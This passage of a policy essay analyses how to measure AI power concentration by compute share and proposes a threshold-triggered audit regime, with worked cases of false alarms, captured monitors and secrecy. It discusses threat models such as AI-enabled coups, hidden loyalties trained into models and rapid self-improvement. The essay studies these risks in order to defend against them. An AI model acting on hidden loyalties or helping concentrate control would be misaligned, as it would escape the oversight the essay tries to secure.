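| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% |

These shares depend heavily on what the total includes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI at only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute. It leaves out the machines that Microsoft and others use to run OpenAI's models for their own customers. Those machines might add about 25% to OpenAI's figure, and a similar amount might be added to Anthropic's. Including these additions would raise OpenAI's share of the five to about 32%.

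A second indicator is who owns the chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds. The two figures are unlikely to both be right, because Epoch AI puts Meta at roughly 10% of the world total, which leaves about 61% for those three and Oracle combined. Epoch AI acknowledges in *AI Chip Owners* that it has no definitive breakdown of ownership.

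Ownership is also a poor indicator of who decides what the chips do. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so an ownership threshold would flag the companies they rent from.

The third candidate is use by the public. The consultancy Fideres estimates that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accounted for about 91% of consumer model use in 2026, up from around 85% in 2025. This measure is relevant to control over what people know and believe, but it leaves out military and government systems and the models that developers keep for their own staff.

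Which developer leads also depends on the measure. OpenAI used the most compute at the end of 2025, but by August 2026 Anthropic led on annualised revenue, with a reported $65 billion against just over $40 billion for OpenAI (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). The OECD finds that developers have repeatedly overtaken each other in model quality, while the supply of compute, data and skills has remained concentrated.

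None of the three indicators directly measures the conditions that worry researchers most. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* considers a coup most likely if one project has much more powerful AI than its competitors, or if armed forces deploy fully autonomous systems. Compute is a rough guide to the first condition but doesn't indicate the second. It is still the best trigger of the three, because developers usually need it before they can build a powerful model and because it leaves physical traces. For example, OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to supply about 1.5 million US homes.

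### The closest existing rules

Nobody appears to have published a proposal that attaches a presumption to act, or a duty to explain inaction, to an indicator of AI power concentration. Stead and Hobbs set no thresholds. The proposed AI Power Disparity Index is intended for policymakers to use much as competition authorities use measures of market concentration, but the proposal does not specify what they should have to do at any given level. One reason may be that few people work on the problem. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours reports knowing of only a few dozen.

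Several proposals contain parts of this design. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends independent oversight bodies that can compel evidence, and expiry dates for the authority that institutions give to AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a case for regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating each model, which suits an indicator based on a company's total compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats training compute as a first filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny, but does not apply it to their owners' power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a warning method from intelligence agencies, with indicators and responses agreed in advance, but applies it to AI that escapes human control.

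The nearest working law covers company mergers. US courts presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the market too concentrated, and the companies then have to rebut the presumption. Courts usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI):

HHI = sum of the squares of each company's percentage share

A Department of Justice document cites a January 2024 ruling that accepted the presumption based on both the HHI and a market share above 30%. The HHI for the five developers' compute is about 2,200, and the 2023 US merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. However, use of compute is not a market in the legal sense, and leaving out smaller developers raises the figure.

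Merger law has two lessons for AI monitoring. First, a presumption can weaken without being repealed, as a California Law Revision Commission memorandum describes in its history of the merger rule. Second, thresholds need testing against outcomes. Wohlleben (2025) found that a rule based only on the change in the HHI might detect some price increases better than the 2023 guidelines do. Researchers cannot run such a test for extreme AI power concentration because it has not happened.

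Merger law also applies only when companies combine, so it would not cover a developer that reached 60% of national compute by buying chips. EU gatekeeper designation covers companies that grew by themselves, but its thresholds are based on financial size and user numbers, and its duties are designed to protect competition.

### Who should have to act or explain

The same indicator can put a duty on three bodies. One is the company, which could have to accept an inspection when it crosses a threshold or show why one is unnecessary. The company has the best information and the strongest motive to slant it, so this duty works only if a reviewer can demand documents, as the European Commission can.

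Comply-or-explain duties are harder to apply to a government that gains too much power through AI, because it writes the rules and often employs the people who enforce them. Its power also may not show up in compute figures. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) studied six government AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. It found that pooling administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment helped enable authoritarianism, and that executive-run systems in security and the military often escaped formal oversight. A better indicator for governments might therefore be the number of official databases that one agency's AI can search, and the legislature or a court could act as reviewer.

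The third option is to place the duty on the monitoring body. This body is prone to inaction bias, so Goodhart's idea of making authorities justify inaction fits best here. This option also avoids asking a powerful company to judge itself.

### A worked example

Suppose a country passes a law that requires an audit by default whenever one developer holds more than a set share of the nation's compute. All the numbers in this design are hypothetical.

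| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | One developer's share of national frontier computing capacity |
| Threshold | Above 40% for two consecutive quarters |
| Default | An independent audit of who can use and instruct the developer's systems |
| Addressee | The monitoring body |
| Deadline | 30 days to start the audit or publish reasons against set tests |
| Reviewer | An outside panel, which has 20 days to rule |
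| Consequence of silence or rejection | The audit starts |
| Life of an exemption | Six months |

National frontier capacity here means all the compute that the country's leading developers use, wherever the machines are. Counting only machines inside the country would let a developer lower its share by moving them abroad. It would also make countries harder to compare, because 72% of the compute shipped worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. "Developer" should also cover partners. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) defines a single developer so that it can include several legal entities in a formal partnership, which stops them from splitting a project to stay below a limit.

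The audit would establish who can run the most capable models without the usual restrictions, who can change the instructions they follow, and whether the company keeps records that those people cannot erase. It would also look for hidden loyalties, since Forethought warns that a chief executive could train AI to serve one person without others noticing. The auditors could use as a standard Anthropic's recommendation that controls on insiders should include the chief executive.

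The monitor can avoid the audit only by showing one of the following:

- corrected data put the share at 40% or less in at least one of the two quarters
- someone else decides what enough of the compute does to bring the developer's own share to 40% or less
- an independent audit answered the same questions within the past six months, and nothing important has changed since

The law would rule out other reasons, such as the quality of the developer's products or the need to compete with foreign rivals. These may be good arguments about what to do after an audit, but they are not evidence of who controls the systems. The EU's Digital Markets Act similarly excludes efficiency arguments from a company's rebuttal.

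This is a rebuttable presumption, because the audit starts if the monitor says nothing. The audit should also start if the panel misses its deadline. Otherwise a monitor could submit weak reasons in the hope that the panel would not review them in time.

### A false alarm

In this invented case, the country's developers use compute equal to 20 million H100s. The monitor attributes 8.4 million of these, or 42%, to Developer A in two consecutive quarters. But A has leased a data centre equivalent to 1 million H100s to a rival, which runs its own models there. A's correct share is therefore 7.4 million of the 20 million, or 37%.

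On day 12 the monitor publishes the correction. The panel checks the lease and some usage records and accepts the exemption on day 25, avoiding an unnecessary audit that an automatic trigger would have started.

Errors like this are realistic. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Moving that capacity from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures would raise Anthropic's share from 19% to 24% and halve SpaceXAI's to 5%. The underlying estimates are also rough, because for the biggest owners of Nvidia chips Epoch AI combines company disclosures with analysts' estimates and adjusts the result. Authorities monitoring AI in finance, a narrower field, have similar trouble. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, found that they lacked agreed definitions and struggled to compare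 countries.

Google DeepMind's share of the five could have been anywhere from 14% to 44% in December 2025, but either extreme would require its true figure to be at one end of Epoch AI's range and everyone else's to be at the other, which is unlikely. If only DeepMind's figure was at the top of its range, its share would be 36%. A false crossing of 40% would therefore have needed several errors in the same direction, though this is quite possible when all the estimates rely on similar methods.

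Bad data can also hide a real crossing of the 40% threshold, and the design doesn't prevent this. If the monitor records 37% when the true figure is 42%, nobody has to explain anything. A partial remedy is to require the monitor to publish the range around its estimate every quarter and, whenever the top of that range exceeds 40%, to say what it is doing to narrow the range.

### A real concentration

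Suppose Developer A's share does rise, from 36% to 39%, 42% and then 45%. The monitor is reluctant to act because A is the country's most valuable company and several ministries use its models. On day 29 the monitor publishes a statement saying that the market is dynamic, customers can switch, and the leading developer has changed three times in four years.

The statement addresses none of the three tests, so the panel rejects it on day 41 and the audit begins, even though everything in it may be true and the OECD's findings would support some of it. Under a bare duty to explain, the matter would have ended on day 29.

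The auditors find that eleven people can use A's best internal model without leaving a record, and that two of them can change its instructions alone. Nobody has misused the model so far. The law does not let the auditors order any changes, so A's board, its regulators and the legislature will decide what happens next. The design has given them specific facts to act on instead of just a suspicious number, but A still has 45% of the compute.

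### A monitor that works for the actor it watches

In the last case, the president appoints the monitor's director and can dismiss the director at will. The government uses Developer A for military planning and does not want outsiders to see how.

The appointment is plausible. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* describes a Supreme Court decision that left the Federal Trade Commission, long an independent regulator, as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is.

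To protect the president, the director could publish weak reasons, but an independent panel would reject them. The director could also report A's share as 39.8%, so that the panel never gets a case. A third option is to start the audit on the first day but hire a friendly auditor. That would be token compliance, like the token rise in bank capital that Goodhart expected from a reluctant committee.

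The law must therefore also let the panel, rather than the monitor, choose the auditor. It must let people other than the monitor, such as rival developers, A's employees or a minority in the legislature, bring the panel evidence that A has crossed the threshold. Opera used a comparable right when it challenged the European Commission's decision to spare Microsoft's browser, although it lost.

None of this helps if the president also appoints the panel. A captured panel would approve the same exemption every six months, and the country would probably be worse off than with no rule, because each approval would look like an independent finding.

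### Captured reviewers and secret reasons

Critics could fairly say that this makes the whole design depend on the panel, and that a very powerful company or government is the kind of actor that can capture it. Stead and Hobbs include corporate capture of governance bodies among the ways AI could concentrate political power.

The voting rule can make capture harder. Suppose five separate institutions each appoint one member for a fixed term, and an exemption needs four votes. A president who controls three members would have a simple majority but could not secure an exemption. Two stubborn members could also force an unnecessary audit, but that seems acceptable because such an audit does limited harm compared with what could follow from missing a concentration of power.

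The panel also needs to be able to check whether what it reads is accurate. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns government agencies that use AI, argues that courts can verify that an agency produced its documents and followed its procedures, but not that the documents are accurate. It also warns that auditors inside an agency may share the blind spots of the teams they review, and proposes combining internal experts with outside auditors and central review of the most important systems. A panel of judges with no technical staff would likewise be unable to check accuracy, and a panel of engineers who hoped to work for Developer A might share the developer's blind spots.

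Secrecy is a harder problem because some of it is legitimate. A developer does not want rivals to learn how it trains its models, and an army does not want to reveal which systems it relies on. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that a reviewer can see the evidence but be unable to publish the most informative parts.

The panel should therefore see everything, with security clearance where necessary, while the public gets a shorter version that names the test, the corrected share and how each member voted. An exemption that relies mostly on secret evidence could lapse after three months instead of six. Congress brought highly classified weapons programmes under the Nunn-McCurdy procedure in 2024, so secret programmes need not be exempt. But a government could refuse the clearances to hide something, and outsiders would struggle to tell a real security concern from an excuse. The best available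 answer is to treat a refusal as silence, which starts the audit, though this would work only if the government let the auditors in.

### Power that arrives before the deadline

The timetable is probably the design's biggest weakness. Epoch AI published its estimates for December 2025 in September 2026, more than eight months later. With the same delay, a developer that passed 40% on 1 January would complete its second quarter above the threshold at the end of June, and the figures for that quarter would appear the following March. After 50 more days for the monitor and the panel, the audit would start in late April, almost 16 months after the crossing. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a developer's compute would grow more than sixfold between the crossing and the audit.

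Waiting is also risky in ordinary competition policy. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* warns that acting too late could entrench the advantages of large technology companies.

Requiring developers to report their compute within 30 days of each quarter's end would remove seven months of the delay. A higher threshold, say 50%, could apply after a single quarter. Takeovers need their own trigger because they can change shares suddenly. Wheeler's *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) argues that a crash could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. On the December 2025 estimates, a merger between any two of the three largest developers would have given the combined firm a share of 45% or more.

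Slower changes leave enough time. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* considers a scenario in which the two leaders' compute grows a third faster each year than the world total. If OpenAI outgrew the combined total of the five at that rate, its share would take about 14 months to go from 28% to 40%. The leader may also change before then, since *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing only threefold a year.

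But quarterly figures can't give warning of a sudden seizure of power. Stead and Hobbs note that one developer could pull ahead quickly if AI begins to improve itself, or that someone could instantly take control of existing systems through hacking or force. The first scenario is harder to dismiss since Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research. A compute share can warn of gradual concentration, but the faster kinds need controls that are in place before an attempt begins.

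### Explanations as cover for inaction

A published explanation can do harm even if everyone follows the procedure. Journalists and legislators who, without the rule, might have asked questions about one company having 42% of the nation's compute may stop asking once they read that an official body looked into it and found no need for an audit.

The wording of an exemption can reduce this risk. "Threshold crossed, audit suspended until 1 June under the second test" is much less reassuring than "no concerns identified", and more accurate, since none of the tests measures whether the company is safe. The expiry date also helps, because the monitor has to justify the exemption again with new data. Kentucky's judges could reuse the same few words indefinitely, but under this design each renewal goes back to a panel that can compare it with the last one.

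The risk remains serious if the panel is weak, which is a good reason to keep some of the response outside the monitor's control.

### A mixed design

The three situations suggest dividing the response by how much each step costs and whether anyone can undo it.

| Step | How it starts |
|---|---|
| Publish the share, its range of error and the method | Automatically |
| Preserve access logs, model versions and instructions | Automatically |
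| Notify the legislature | Automatically |
| Audit who can use and instruct the systems | Presumed, unless the panel accepts reasons against it |
| Require two people to approve any change to a model's instructions | Presumed after a bad audit, unless the developer shows that it has an equally good control |
| Limit new compute or force a sale | A separate decision by the legislature or a court |

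The automatic steps make a wrong exemption less damaging. If the panel wrongly suspends an audit for six months, the logs from those months still exist, and the next auditor can find out what happened. The legislature also knows that the threshold was crossed, whatever the monitor thinks of it.

Some invented figures help to show which steps should be automatic. Suppose there are ten threshold crossings in twenty years, and three reflect real concentrations of power. The automatic steps cost $1 million each time, and an audit costs $20 million. Making the audit automatic too would cost 10 × 21 = $210 million. Under the mixed design, the panel might wrongly allow two audits after false alarms and wrongly suspend one after a real concentration. There would then be four prompt audits, and the total cost would be 10 × 1 + 4 × 20 = $90 million.

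The mixed design saves $120 million but delays one badly needed audit. If that delay gave someone time to entrench control over a country, the harm would far outweigh the saving. On cost alone, then, the audit should probably be automatic, and the presumption should start with the more expensive steps after it.

The best argument for keeping the audit presumptive is that audits have dangers beyond their financial cost. Auditors need access to models and secrets that a hostile state would want to steal. A government could also use repeated audits to punish a developer that refused to cooperate with it. Stead and Hobbs treat the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning of how such risks could develop. The power to send inspectors into AI companies is itself a form of power over AI, and requiring the government to meet a test, or letting a panel stop it, protects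 against abuse. A reasonable compromise would be to make the first audit of any developer automatic and later ones presumptive.

The automatic steps also carry some risk. Publishing the fact that a threshold has been crossed could move share prices or encourage a foreign government to speed up its own programme, and nobody can take the information back. Preserved logs may contain users' private conversations, so the law would have to restrict who can open them.

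### Where the mixed design still fails

An automatic step still needs someone to carry it out. If the monitor calculates the share, a captured monitor can block every automatic step by reporting 39.8%, just below the 40% threshold. The duty to preserve records should therefore fall directly on any developer whose own figures exceed 40%, with penalties for deleting them, and more than one body should be able to notify the legislature. Even then, a developer and a monitor that both lied could keep the rule from applying, unless an employee or a rival had evidence and was willing to use it.

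Honest companies can also stay below the threshold without becoming less powerful. A developer at 39% could rely on an informal alliance with another at 35%, which a definition based on formal partnerships would miss. A better algorithm could give a developer with 20% of the compute a much stronger model than anyone else's. Conversely, a developer's share rises if a rival leaves the market, even if its own compute stays the same. Without SpaceXAI, OpenAI's share of the December 2025 total would have been 32% instead of 28%.

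The rule could miss government power almost entirely. *From Democracies to Autocracies* found that fragmented systems can also support authoritarianism, because responsibility is spread so widely that nobody answers for the whole. A state that builds surveillance from a dozen modest systems, each bought from a different supplier, might never bring any developer near 40%. Counting the databases each agency can search would catch some of this, but the security services would probably have the strongest grounds for keeping that count secret.

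Notifying the legislature is useful only if some of its members are willing to act. If the governing party has a large majority and benefits from the concentration, it can do nothing or raise the threshold to 60%. Requiring a supermajority would slow such a change, but a government that had already escaped its other constraints could ignore that requirement too.
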